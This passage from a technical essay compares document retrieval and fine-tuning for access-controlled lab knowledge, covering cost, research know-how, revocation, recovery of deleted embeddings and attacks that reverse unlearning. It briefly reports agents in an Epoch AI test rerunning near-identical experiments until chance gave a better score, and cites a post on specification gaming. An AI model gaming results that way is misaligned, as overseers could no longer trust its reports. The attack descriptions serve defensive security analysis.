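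Combining the two methods carries the security risks of both if the lab trains on the same documents it retrieves. It would be safer to fine-tune a shared model only on documents that all its users may read, and to keep the recipe in the retrieval store. The model might then understand the lab's terminology and projects without learning the recipe. These experiments don't show how much that would help, because they used the same material for training and retrieval.

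### The costs of putting documents in the context

Retrieval has practical disadvantages. The lab pays for the retrieved text with every question, and users wait while the model processes it. The number of passages also affects accuracy in ways that are hard to predict. In one of Ovadia and colleagues' tests, Mistral scored 61.5% with one retrieved passage, 68.1% with two and 63.0% with three. Lampinen and colleagues had to cut their largest document sets to an eighth of their size before putting them in the context, because the extra text interfered with the model's answers. They used a 2024 model, and newer ones may handle long contexts better.

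To compare the computation required, suppose that retrieval adds 20,000 tokens to each query and that the assistant has 8 billion parameters. Processing or generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on one takes six. Each query therefore needs an extra 20,000 × 2 × 8 billion, or 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup>, operations. On a chip that sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, this delays the answer by 0.8 seconds.

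For the training cost, take Han and colleagues' most expensive run. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote 700 million tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on them:

700 million × (2 × 70 billion + 6 × 8 billion) ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations.

They calculate that this would take 18.5 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip at its maximum speed. At a fifth of that speed and an assumed price of $3 per hour, it would cost about $280. Dividing the training cost by the cost per query gives a break-even point of about 411,000 queries. If 300 users each ask 20 questions a day, the lab reaches that point in 69 days. But if the documents change and the lab retrains every month, users ask only 180,000 questions between training runs, so retrieval is cheaper.

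Caching favours retrieval further. The system can save the model's calculations for text it has already read and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one, the break-even point rises to about 750,000 queries when half of the retrieved tokens are cached, and to 4.1 million when all of them are. In practice, the system retrieves different passages for different questions, so caching mostly helps with follow-up questions in the same conversation.

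The recipe is an exception because it is only about 24,000 tokens long. The assistant can put nearly all of it in the context for every question from the ten researchers, so it is easy to cache and a search can miss little of it. By Han and colleagues' estimate, an 8-billion-parameter model would need to train on text 142 times as long as the recipe to match retrieval. That training would break even after about 2,000 uncached queries or 20,000 cached ones, which is 10 or 100 days at 200 questions a day. But the training would cost less than two dollars at the same assumed prices, so computing costs give the lab little reason to prefer either method for a secret of this size.

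## Experiments on whether retrieval conveys research know-how

The comparisons of retrieval and fine-tuning above mostly tested models on facts. A researcher planning a training run also needs know-how. A recipe may give a peak learning rate of 0.0003, but someone who has done many runs knows how far to lower it for a bigger model, and whether a sudden jump in the loss will pass or ruin the run.

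Know-how may behave differently from facts, partly because people write so little of it down. Neither retrieval nor fine-tuning can supply what nobody has written. Using knowledge also takes practice. A programmer who has read the manual for an unfamiliar code library still makes mistakes until she has worked with it for a while. Retrieval lets a model see the manual, but fine-tuning on worked tasks, rather than on the manual itself, can also give it practice in using the library.

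### Seeing the documentation and using the library

Private code libraries are a convenient test of this because software can check within seconds whether a program works. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used two recent public libraries as stand-ins for private ones: ndonnx, which has 179 functions for working with arrays of numbers, and numba-cuda, which has 725 for programming Nvidia chips. The models they later trained had little prior knowledge of either library. When the models were asked to write out a function's inputs from its name alone, none got more than 0.22% right for ndonnx or 7.3% for numba-cuda on a single try. The researchers wrote 356 programming tasks, which needed an average of 4.6 ndonnx functions or 6.7 numba-cuda functions each.

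They first gave models the exact documentation of every function a task needed and nothing else, which is better than any real search could do. With this documentation, DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) solved 39.04% of the numba-cuda tasks on a single attempt, up from 29.95% without it, and 37.87% of the ndonnx tasks, up from 27.22%. The failures came mostly from misusing the functions, not from missing information. In one case, the documentation required at least one input to a multiplication to be an ndonnx array, but a smaller model passed in ordinary data.

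Zhang and colleagues then had models practise, using a method they call PriCoder. The model reads the descriptions of a few functions and writes a task that uses them, with a solution. It then combines these tasks into harder ones. Software discards solutions that fail automatically generated tests, and a language model rejects tasks that are unrealistic or solved wrongly. Only 15 to 44% of the programs that reached the testing step passed it. The researchers fine-tuned LoRA adapters on exercises that passed both checks, 20,000 for ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda.

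The exercises raised the untouched models' scores by 13.53 to 31.66 percentage points, depending on the model, the library and how many attempts the test allowed. Those models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so these gains shouldn't be compared with the nine points DeepSeek-V3 gained from documentation. The table compares the methods on the same models by the share of tasks solved on a single attempt. The column for searched documentation gives the best of three search methods.

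| Library and model | Nothing added | Searched documentation | Exact documentation | Retrieved exercises | Trained on exercises | Trained, plus exact documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ndonnx, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 20.4% | 18.8% | 38.1% | not tested | 48.2% | 55.4% |
| ndonnx, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 23.4% | 29.4% | 52.6% | 41.9% | 48.0% | 56.4% |
| ndonnx, Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 15.7% | 30.4% | 22.1% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
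| numba-cuda, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 10.6% | 11.2% | 18.0% | not tested | 24.1% | 28.7% |
| numba-cuda, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 16.0% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 31.0% | 35.6% | 38.2% |
| numba-cuda, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 9.6% | 13.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% |

Training easily beat searched documentation, but the searches found only 4 to 23% of the functions that the tasks needed. An agent that searches repeatedly would probably find many more. Exact documentation is the fairer comparison, and training beat it in five of the six rows. Using both gave the best result every time.

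The most informative column is the one for retrieved exercises, where the untrained model got the four most similar exercises from the collection that the trained model had learned from. These exercises closed 38 to 76% of the gap between the untrained model alone and the trained model, and on numba-cuda they helped more than the exact documentation did. So a good part of training's apparent advantage comes from using worked examples instead of manuals, and a lab can put worked examples in a document store. The remaining gap of five to ten points may exist because training covers thousands of exercises and the context held only four.

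A lab that fine-tunes its assistant directly on its internal codebase could make it worse at programming. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on numba-cuda's source code instead of exercises, its score fell from 16.0% to 2.4%. Putting the source code in the context was just as harmful for numba-cuda but made little difference for ndonnx. Training on exercises for one library didn't help with the other, which suggests that the models had learned to use a particular library and not just the format of the test.

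Retrieval also lowered Qwen's score on ordinary programming tasks that needed neither library. The score fell from 85.4% to 59.0% when the system always fetched numba-cuda documentation, because the model tried to use the functions described there. The trained model scored 84.0%. An agent that decides when to search should avoid most of this loss.

### Writing lessons down as the assistant works

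The exercises in PriCoder are text, as is anything else a model writes down after trying something. MemCoder stores such text and retrieves it later, without changing the model's weights. *Learning from Execution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests MemCoder on the same two libraries, and two of MemCoder's developers also worked on PriCoder. The model writes a program, and software runs it against tests. If the program works, MemCoder stores the code as an example. If it fails, a language model decides which function caused the problem and writes a short guideline on how to avoid it. MemCoder keeps separate entries for single functions, pairs of functions that work together, and whole tasks. When a later search finds the same function, the software adds the stored example and guideline to the context.

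For example, one program failed because it compared ordinary data with an ndonnx array. The stored guideline was to convert such data first. The function's documentation was not clear enough for the model to do this, but the model did it when the guideline was in its context.

MemCoder raised scores by an average of 18.41 points over ordinary documentation search, across five models and three search methods. It also helped the two larger models. With one search method, GLM-4-Plus, a large commercial model, rose from 33.1% to 69.2% on ndonnx, compared with 56.2% when it had the exact documentation but no stored lessons. The gains were uneven, and with another search method the same model gained only two points on numba-cuda.

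Three of the small models appear in both studies, which allows a rough comparison with training. With the best search method for each model, MemCoder solved 34.5 to 51.4% of the ndonnx tasks, and the models trained with PriCoder solved 32.3 to 48.2%. On numba-cuda, MemCoder solved 32.9 to 46.0% and the trained models solved 23.6 to 35.6%. The studies used different settings, and MemCoder had a considerable advantage because it found out after each task whether its program had passed the benchmark's own tests. The trained models had practised only on tests that a model had made up. Even so, this is good evidence that retrieval can deliver a lot of know-how without putting it into the weights, once that know-how exists as text.

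A stored lesson is also easy to inspect, which matters because some lessons are wrong. Li and colleagues checked 150 of MemCoder's judgements and guidelines by hand and found 81% of them correct. For lessons about whole tasks, the figure was 70%. A person can correct a bad guideline by editing it, whereas the effect of a bad training example is harder to find. Access control works the same way for lessons as for other documents, but a lesson may reveal what the assistant was reading when it wrote it, so a lesson from work on the recipe needs the recipe's ACL.

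MemCoder works because its feedback is fast and clear. Testing a program takes seconds and returns a definite error, whereas learning a lesson about data mixes may take a training run of several weeks. Even then, the result can be ambiguous because training is noisy and people usually change several things at once. An assistant can't learn hundreds of such lessons by trial and error, but a lab already has the results of all its past runs.

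### Learning judgement from past results

A model might learn from past results to judge which idea will work before anyone tries it, which is a large part of what people mean by research taste. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. A model read descriptions of both methods, without results, and predicted which had won on more benchmarks. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others, each with at least one idea that appeared after the model's training data ended. Before each prediction, the system searched for relevant older papers and summarized them.

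The fine-tuned model was right 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored about 51% with the same retrieval. Wen and colleagues report that o3 and the other leading models they tried also did no better than random guessing.

That last comparison depends on what counts as guessing. The researchers asked each question twice, with the two ideas in opposite order, and gave credit only if the model picked the right idea both times. Picking an idea at random and sticking with it scores 50%, choosing at random each time scores 25%, and always picking the first idea scores zero. A model that gave consistent answers on 70% of the pairs, and was right on 73% of those, would score 51% despite having quite good judgement. Part of what GPT-4.1 gained from fine-tuning may therefore be consistency, and the overall score doesn't show how much.

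Retrieval also helped when it gave the model enough detail. On a sample of 600 pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without retrieval, 38.8% when given only the abstracts of the papers it found, and 53.0% when given summaries of the full papers. Abstracts leave out the small comparisons that show which part of a method matters. A lab's own notes contain far more of these comparisons, including unpublished failures, so retrieval may convey more judgement inside a lab than it did here.

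A bigger problem is that the two systems had different information. The fine-tuned model had learned from 6,000 past contests with known winners and could also search, while the untuned model could only search papers. Nobody tried putting the most similar past contests into the untuned model's context, as Zhang and colleagues did with programming exercises. The experiment therefore shows that a model can pick up research judgement from past results, but not that those results have to go into the weights.

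One result does favour fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 scored about 48% after fine-tuning on its own written explanations of the right answers, compared with about 51% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. The researchers suspect that the explanations were poor because the model wasn't good at the task to begin with. If so, an assistant can't be relied on to write useful guidelines about which ideas will work, and the MemCoder approach would be hard to apply.

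Wen and colleagues also compared their system with people. On 45 pairs from language research, the system was right on 29, while the majority vote of five researchers was right on 22. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the system was right on 21. This second test is closer to a lab's real situation, but random picks would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

### How far the judgement carries

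In a May 2026 follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model, on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It scored 77.1%, against 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning, which at first makes forecasting research success look easier. They scored answers as Wen and colleagues had, but put the score for random guessing at 25%.

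The small model's lead over GPT-5 disappeared on 705 pairs from other fields, with results from 2024 or later, where both scored about 46%. The ideas in the main test were new to the model, but they came from the same leaderboards and years as its training data, so it could learn what tends to win on each leaderboard. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test pairs without retrieval, so some of the judgement transfers. By then, however, that version's explanations had shrunk to remarks such as one idea being more recent, which the descriptions didn't mention.

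Narrow judgement could still be very useful to a lab, which mostly needs predictions about its own models and data. But the lab's methods change from month to month, and a model trained on last year's runs may remain biased toward what worked then. Retrieval makes new results available as soon as someone files them.

Training can also teach a model to make better use of documents that stay outside its weights. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models a research question and up to five earlier papers, and asked for a research proposal. A language model then scored how closely each proposal resembled any paper published later. Adding the earlier papers made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-14B's score, which was 62.6 with the question alone and 63.0 with the papers. After fine-tuning on about 2,800 examples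 that spelled out how to find a gap in earlier papers and borrow from them, the model scored 69.7 with the same kind of input.

The score measures how closely proposals resemble what other people went on to do, not whether they are right. Most of the gains were in the hypotheses and methods. Experiment plans improved only slightly for this model and got worse for Llama 3.1 8B. But the training examples can come from papers that every user is allowed to read, so this method would suit a lab that keeps the recipe in the document store.

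### Handing an agent the key insight

Besides predicting a winner or writing a proposal, an agent has to get the idea to run. Some experiments test this directly by giving agents a written description of an improvement and asking them to reproduce it.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. Each of the benchmark's 19 tasks starts from one record's code and asks the agent to match the next record. The score is the share of the speed-up that the agent recovers,

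(*t*<sub>old</sub> − *t*<sub>agent</sub>) / (*t*<sub>old</sub> − *t*<sub>new</sub>).

If the old record is ten minutes, the new one is eight and the agent gets to nine, it has recovered half.

The agents received either no hint or one or more of three kinds: pseudocode for the change, a prose description, and a short paper about it. Without a hint, none of the four models (DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average. Hints raised the scores, so the written information gave the agents some of what they needed. But even with all three hints, they usually fell well short of the human record. Later records, which build on many earlier tricks, were generally harder to reproduce. The agents also gained little from practice within a task, as twenty separate attempts generally worked at least as well as building on earlier ones.

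Those results are dated because the models are from early 2025. Prime Intellect ran the speedrun again in 2026 with newer models and no internet access. It found large differences in how well models chose experiments, carried them out and interpreted noisy results, with Fable 5 among the best. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. In Prime Intellect's earlier runs, agents could read other people's proposed changes, and the company suspects they focused on them too much. If that is right, access to a lab's old ideas could make an assistant less inventive, a drawback of retrieval that tests of factual recall would not detect.

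A forum post, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, describes a similar jump between model generations in a contest to train an image classifier quickly. Fable found changes that beat the existing record, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made small adjustments, such as shortening the run.

The most relevant recent test is *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI. It asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a paper they had never seen. That method, SDPO, has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, so somebody had to check their results.

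The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which could recall its details. They did better than the older models, though neither matched the paper. Astra scored highest, using a method based on a partial version of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but dropped it after several bad results.

Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't isolate how much it helps to have a method in the weights, because Astra had learned about SDPO in training and is also a more capable model that might have done better on any research task. Owen and Bye think that memory explains most of Astra's score, since it searched the code for the name "SDPO" while it worked. The search is evidence that Astra used its memory of SDPO, but it doesn't show how Astra would have scored without it. Measuring that would require training the same model on the same data with the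 SDPO paper left out.

It is much easier to hold the model fixed and change what it can read. The researchers did this too, giving Fable 5 the text of the paper, but it still couldn't match the original result. These were ideal conditions for retrieval, since the model was current and had exactly the right document without having to search for it. Astra, which had the knowledge in its weights, also fell short. In this one test, implementing and debugging the method was an obstacle whether the knowledge was in the weights or in the supplied text. The result doesn't show which approach is better, because no single model was tested with both.

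### What carries over to current assistants

The library studies probably exaggerate how much a current agent would struggle with code, because their models had to write each program in one go, without running it. If the model that passed ordinary data to the multiplication function had been able to run its program, it would have got an error message showing exactly what was wrong, and an agent could have fixed that in a minute. For know-how that a quick test can check, the gap between seeing it and using it is probably much smaller now.

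Model size alone is a poor predictor of how well retrieval or fine-tuning will work. With exact documentation for ndonnx, the much larger DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer tasks than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (37.9% against 52.6%). Larger models didn't benefit less from training. Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 26, 25 and 29 points from the same exercises, and GPT-4.1 gained about 25 points from past research results, compared with 9 for the weaker GPT-3.5. If this pattern continues, fine-tuning today's models on a lab's results could help the lab more than the published numbers suggest. However, newer models also start from a higher level and are better at using what they read, and nobody has measured which effect is bigger.

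The older results seem most likely to hold for slow and noisy experiments. The models in Epoch AI's test could write and run code very well, but they had trouble telling a real improvement from luck and knowing how long to keep working on a method that at first seems to fail. Experienced researchers have this know-how but seldom write it down.

### The missing experiment

No published study compares retrieval and training on research know-how with a frontier model and a lab's real notes. A lab could do it by choosing a date, say a year ago, and collecting all its notes and results up to then. It would need a model that had not already trained on them. It would then compare five versions of this model:

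- one with no access to the notes
- one that can search the notes as often as it likes
- one that can also search past results arranged as comparisons, with lessons drawn from them
- one fine-tuned on the notes, the comparisons and exercises based on them, without search
- one with both the fine-tuning and the search

Without the third version, the experiment would repeat the flaw in the forecasting studies, where only the trained model learned from past results in a usable form.

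One part of the test would need little compute. Each version would see the plans for two runs that the lab did after the chosen date and predict which turned out better. Reliably telling 60% accuracy from 70% takes about 350 pairs per version, or fewer if every version answers the same questions, and a big lab should have that many. The expensive part would have each version carry out a whole project. At 3,000 GPU-hours per project, as in Epoch AI's test, five attempts by each of the five versions would take 75,000 GPU-hours, or about $225,000 at $3 per GPU-hour, which a leading lab could easily afford.

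The lab should also have its own researchers answer the same prediction questions without an assistant. If they clearly outperform even the assistant with both fine-tuning and search, they probably know things that are not in the notes. In that case, the lab would benefit more from writing those things down than from choosing between fine-tuning and search.

Finally, a colleague without clearance should ask the fine-tuned versions for advice on planning a run, which the extraction experiments didn't test. The lab could then check how much the advice improves the colleague's plans.

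## Withdrawing access and tracing use

The comparisons so far assume that permissions stay fixed, but labs change them often. When a researcher leaves a project, the assistant should stop helping her with the recipe but keep helping the other nine. When the lab withdraws a document, the assistant should stop using it to help anyone. The lab may also split or merge compartments, which changes who may see what.

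In all of these cases, a researcher who loses access keeps what she has already learned, such as the recipe's learning rate, whether it came from a document store or a fine-tuned model. Revoking her access still protects the parts she never opened, the details she can't remember, and whatever the team adds later.

### A researcher leaves on Monday

Suppose one of the ten people leaves the project at 9:00 on Monday. The table shows what happens next under each design, assuming the search index copies permissions from the lab's file system once an hour.

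| Time | Document store | Model fine-tuned on the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | An administrator removes her name from the recipe's ACL | An administrator removes her name from the model's list of users |
| 9:20 | Her search still returns the recipe, because the index has the old ACL | The login system refuses her a new session |
| 10:00 | The index copies the new ACL, and new searches leave the recipe out | No change |
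| 11:00 | An agent she started at 8:30 still has the recipe in its context | A session she opened at 8:30 still answers her questions |
| Tuesday | Her assistant's saved memories still include the recipe's learning rate | The same |
| Next month | She can still open a summary of the recipe that a colleague saved in a shared folder | A copy of the adapter file on her workstation still works |

The lab can shorten the delay at 9:20 by sending permission changes to the index at once, but where the software filters still matters. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) measured what happens when a vector store hides an item. The software never returned a hidden item if it checked each match after the search, but when the filter ran inside the index, about 29 to 48% of test queries on one database still returned the item immediately after the update. Filtering inside the index is otherwise the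 better choice because it avoids empty results. A lab can get both advantages by filtering inside the index and then checking the few chunks it finds against the current ACL before they enter the context.

Delays inside the database can be very short. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between updating a document's record and updating its embedding, though the gap grew when the system was busy. Faulty filters may be a bigger problem. When the researchers simulated bugs in filters that ran in the application, 2 of 1,000 queries leaked another group's data, while none leaked when the database did the filtering. The leak rate depends on which bugs they chose to simulate, so it is weak evidence of how often real filters fail.

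Withdrawing access is harder for running sessions because the software checks permissions when it fetches the text. Removing a researcher from a recipe's access control list has no effect on a copy already in an agent's context. The lab therefore has to record which documents each session has read, and end the sessions that contain the recipe when it removes the researcher's name.

Saved answers, summaries and memories need a similar record. The software should store the identity of the source document with each saved item and look up the document's current ACL each time somebody opens the item. Storing a copy of the recipe's ACL is not enough, because on Monday that copy still has ten names. The software can't check access to text that people have pasted into their own files. To reduce that problem, RAND calls for copies that expire.

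Access to a fine-tuned model is simpler to withdraw because one list controls who may use it. But Bhatt and colleagues' rule allows a model only to people who may read everything it was trained on, so a researcher who loses access to one training document loses the whole model. Suppose researchers A and B share a model trained on documents 1 to 4. If B loses access to document 4, B may no longer use the model, although B may still read the other three documents. The lab can train a new model for B on those three. With a document store, B loses only document 4, starting at the next permission update.

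### Withdrawing a document from the store

If the lab decides on Wednesday that the note on failed runs is too sensitive even for the remaining nine, the software can delete all of the note's chunks with one command, because each chunk in the store carries the ID of its source document. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends deleting all of a document's old chunks before adding new ones whenever the document changes, so that no outdated fragments remain. In a distributed database, the new chunks may take seconds to minutes to become searchable, which is inconvenient but doesn't leak anything.

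The assistant may also have written summaries and guidelines from the note, and these have their own IDs. An embedding by itself doesn't record who may read it or what has replaced it, so the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) considers it nearly impossible for a vector store to pass a deletion on to material derived from the deleted item. Labels solve this if the software attaches them to everything it derives from a document. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* shows how precise the labels should be by comparing the removal of planted items by source, by batch and by each item's exact history. All three methods caught every planted item, but collateral removal of other material was about 83% by source, 43% by batch and zero by exact history.

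Software that marks a record as withdrawn may still return it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested this on five systems that store an agent's memories. They loaded each with an old company policy that permitted something harmful, such as deleting all backups after a suspected breach, and a new policy that forbade it. They then queried each system with an ordinary question and gave the results to an agent.

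Some systems never recorded that the old policy was void, including mem0 when it had to infer the change from ordinary text. Zep recorded the change but didn't show the application which records it had revoked, so the application couldn't filter them out. Graphiti showed which records were marked as revoked but still returned the old policy, as did mem0 with one setting changed. In those two configurations, the old policy ranked above the new one in all nine scenarios, and agents took the harmful action in more than 40% of trials. The tests concerned outdated facts rather than lost clearance, but a lab that withdraws a memory by marking it depends on the same mechanism. It therefore needs software that checks the mark on every read, as Shen and colleagues propose.

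Deleted embeddings can also remain on disk. Removing an embedding from the usual kind of vector index would break the links that searches follow, so many databases hide it instead. In *Ghost Vectors* (2026), Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues deleted 500 of 5,000 records from the database ChromaDB, then read the index file directly and recovered all 500 embeddings almost unchanged. The FAISS index they tested has no delete function, and Weaviate's files grew after the deletion.

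A ready-made decoder recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places in 98 deleted biographies. It recovered almost nothing from hospital notes full of doctors' shorthand, which it wasn't trained on. It might also fail on a recipe full of settings and abbreviations, but somebody who copies the file can wait for a better decoder. The attack requires access to the storage or a backup, so the risk comes from thieves and administrators, not from the researcher who left on Monday.

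Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key when deleting them. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records and reduced recovery to zero. In principle, it also makes the copies in old backups unreadable, as long as the backups don't include the key. They warn that an ordinary database delete can leave the key on disk too.

### Retraining the model without the document

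A lab that has trained the failed-runs note into a model can protect the note immediately by closing the model to everyone or by going back to a version saved before the note was in the training data. It can then fine-tune that earlier version again without the note. Retraining from the earlier version is the only certain way to remove the note's influence from the weights, provided the lab knows every place the note appeared.

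For a small model, retraining is cheap. The 700-million-token run priced earlier cost about $280, but most of that paid for writing the synthetic text, which the lab can reuse. Training alone takes

700 million × 6 × 8 billion ≈ 3.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations,

or roughly a day on one chip and $70 at the same assumed prices. A model with a hundred times as many parameters would cost about $7,000. The lab would also have to test the new model before its staff could rely on it.

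Removing a note from a model's weights takes much more work if the lab trained on it early, because every later adjustment depends partly on the earlier ones. If the lab used the note in the model's original training, it has to repeat all the training from that point on. For a leading model, that can mean months of work and most of the original cost.

Finding every trace of the note is also difficult. The best methods for teaching documents to a model rewrite each document many times and link it to others, so text generated from another document may contain the note's findings. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a fact can come from records nobody has identified. The fact can also be in a saved memory that was never used in training, where retraining won't remove it. If the lab trains on session transcripts, they may contain it too.

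### Retraining only one shard

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method called SISA that reduces the computation needed for retraining. The lab divides its training data into S equal shards and trains a separate model on each. To answer a question, the system combines the models' predictions by voting or averaging. Each document is in only one shard, so removing it means retraining one model on about 1/S of the data, or about 5% with 20 shards.

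The saving shrinks quickly if the lab removes many items that are scattered at random. For *K* items removed together, the expected share of the data to retrain is about

1 − (1 − 1/S)<sup>*K*</sup>.

If items are spread at random across 20 shards, removing 10 means retraining on 40% of the data, and removing 60 means retraining on 95%. Withdrawing the recipe's sixty chunks would then take almost as much retraining as starting again. If they were all in one shard, it would mean retraining on 5% of the data. A lab should divide its data by compartment, since people usually withdraw related documents together.

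The lab can shorten retraining a little more by feeding each shard to its model in slices and storing a copy of the weights before each slice. To remove a document, it restarts from the last copy saved before training on that document. According to Bourtoule and colleagues, this speeds up a single removal by at most 1.5 times on average, and the only extra resource it needs is storage.

The disadvantage is that each model learns from less data. In experiments with 20 shards, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on simple classification tasks. ImageNet is a harder test, with 1,000 categories of pictures. There, the share of images with the right label among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points, and processing 39 removals was only 1.36 times faster than full retraining. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points.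 This is closer to a lab's situation, because a lab would fine-tune a capable model rather than train one from scratch.

More shards reduce accuracy further, though not always by much. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) reports that going from 5 to 200 shards lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 78.6% at judging whether film reviews were positive, and cut the time to retrain one shard from 195 milliseconds to 3.5. But classifying reviews takes much less knowledge than planning a training run. A model trained on one shard can't connect its facts with those in another, and averaging the models' answers doesn't make that connection.

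Another problem with using SISA for language models is that every model has to process every question. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) describes the method as impractical for language models because of the cost of storing, retraining and running so many of them, as does the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026). In the $70 example, 20 shards would save about $67 per removal but make each answer about 20 times as expensive to compute, which is not worthwhile for a lab that withdraws documents once a month.

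Newer methods keep the isolation without running many full models. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) trains small LoRA add-ons in sequence, each on one slice of data, and removes a slice by switching off its add-on and all later ones. This needs no retraining, but withdrawing something from the first slice disables every add-on. The lab can limit this loss by training several copies with the slices in different orders.

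*Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) instead merges as many as 2,500 separately fine-tuned models into one. To remove data, it repeats the merge without the model trained on that data. Its merging method was 5 to 80% more accurate than simple averaging. In the experiments on compartments, however, merging adapters for different subjects lost a lot of accuracy, so a lab would need to test the method on its own documents. The modular designs described earlier also suit revocation, because a lab can leave out individual experts or adapters.

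### Unlearning and its reversal

Unlearning is an attempt to change a trained model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain text, called the forget set. One common method runs training in reverse on that text to make it less probable, while training normally on other text to preserve the model's remaining knowledge. Another, called RMU, disturbs the model's internal activations whenever it processes the unwanted subject. Both take far less computation than retraining a large model from scratch.

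Checking that a model no longer gives the forgotten answer is much easier than checking that the information is gone. Deeb and Roger (2024) define the difference precisely in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Let *Y* be the fact, for example whether a run's learning rate was 0.0003 or 0.0006, and let U(θ) be the trained weights θ after unlearning. The fact is gone only if the mutual information I(U(θ); *Y*) is zero, which means that examining the unlearned weights would not help anyone guess *Y*.

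To estimate how much information unlearning leaves in a model's weights, researchers had Llama 3 8B unlearn five groups of unrelated facts, retrained it on four of the groups, and asked it about the fifth. The four groups contain no clues to the fifth, so if the answers come back, they must still have been in the weights. For facts from the model's original training, such as the years of historical events, accuracy returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining.

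Facts added by fine-tuning were easier to remove. After the researchers taught the model invented birthdays and had it unlearn them, two of three methods kept recovery below 35%, not far above guessing, but recovery was still high with the third, RMU. The test can detect hidden birthdays. When the researchers deliberately left them in the model's early layers in another experiment, retraining brought accuracy back to 83%. The result is encouraging for a lab whose secrets enter the model only through fine-tuning, but Deeb and Roger used a single set of fine-tuned facts and advise against relying on it.

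In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) recovered fine-tuned facts that a model had unlearned. The model had learned facts about 200 invented authors and then unlearned those about ten of them. Retraining it on other questions about those ten, such as where they were born, recovered few of their names. Retraining it on the names of different authors, in questions worded like the forgotten ones, recovered many more, and with one unlearning method it restored the names completely. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the standard phrasing, "The full name of the author is", and had affected the names themselves less, so relearning the phrasing brought the names back.

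A lab could accidentally restore information it had made the assistant unlearn. Run logs and configuration files all follow the same format, so fine-tuning the assistant on next month's logs might bring back the learning rate of an unlearned run. Yoon and colleagues found that rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning prevented the names from returning and did less damage to what the model knew about the other authors.

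Tests from the second half of 2026 give a mixed picture:

- *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had unlearned hazardous biology and hacking knowledge. Accuracy rose by 27 points for RMU and 30 for a variant of it.
- *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) needed no retraining. Its models kept about 13% of their knowledge of some news articles after unlearning, and about 54% once the researchers stored the weights at four bits each, a common way to make models cheaper to run.
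- *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that retraining recovered a lot when it used the forgotten examples themselves along with other data, but far less when it used paraphrases or other substitutes.
- *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) retrained models on a tenth of the forgotten text. Its best method stayed close to a model that had never seen the text, which is the result a lab would want.

How much these results matter depends on the adversary. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) restored an erased secret in one to three training steps, but it did so by training on the secret itself, which an attacker would already need to have. Someone who steals the weights and knows part of the recipe has more to gain, because training on that part may bring back the rest. The researcher who left on Monday can only type questions, not retrain the model, so unlearning may be enough to stop her. However, Yoon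 and colleagues cite earlier work in which rephrased or translated questions got forgotten answers out of unlearned models.

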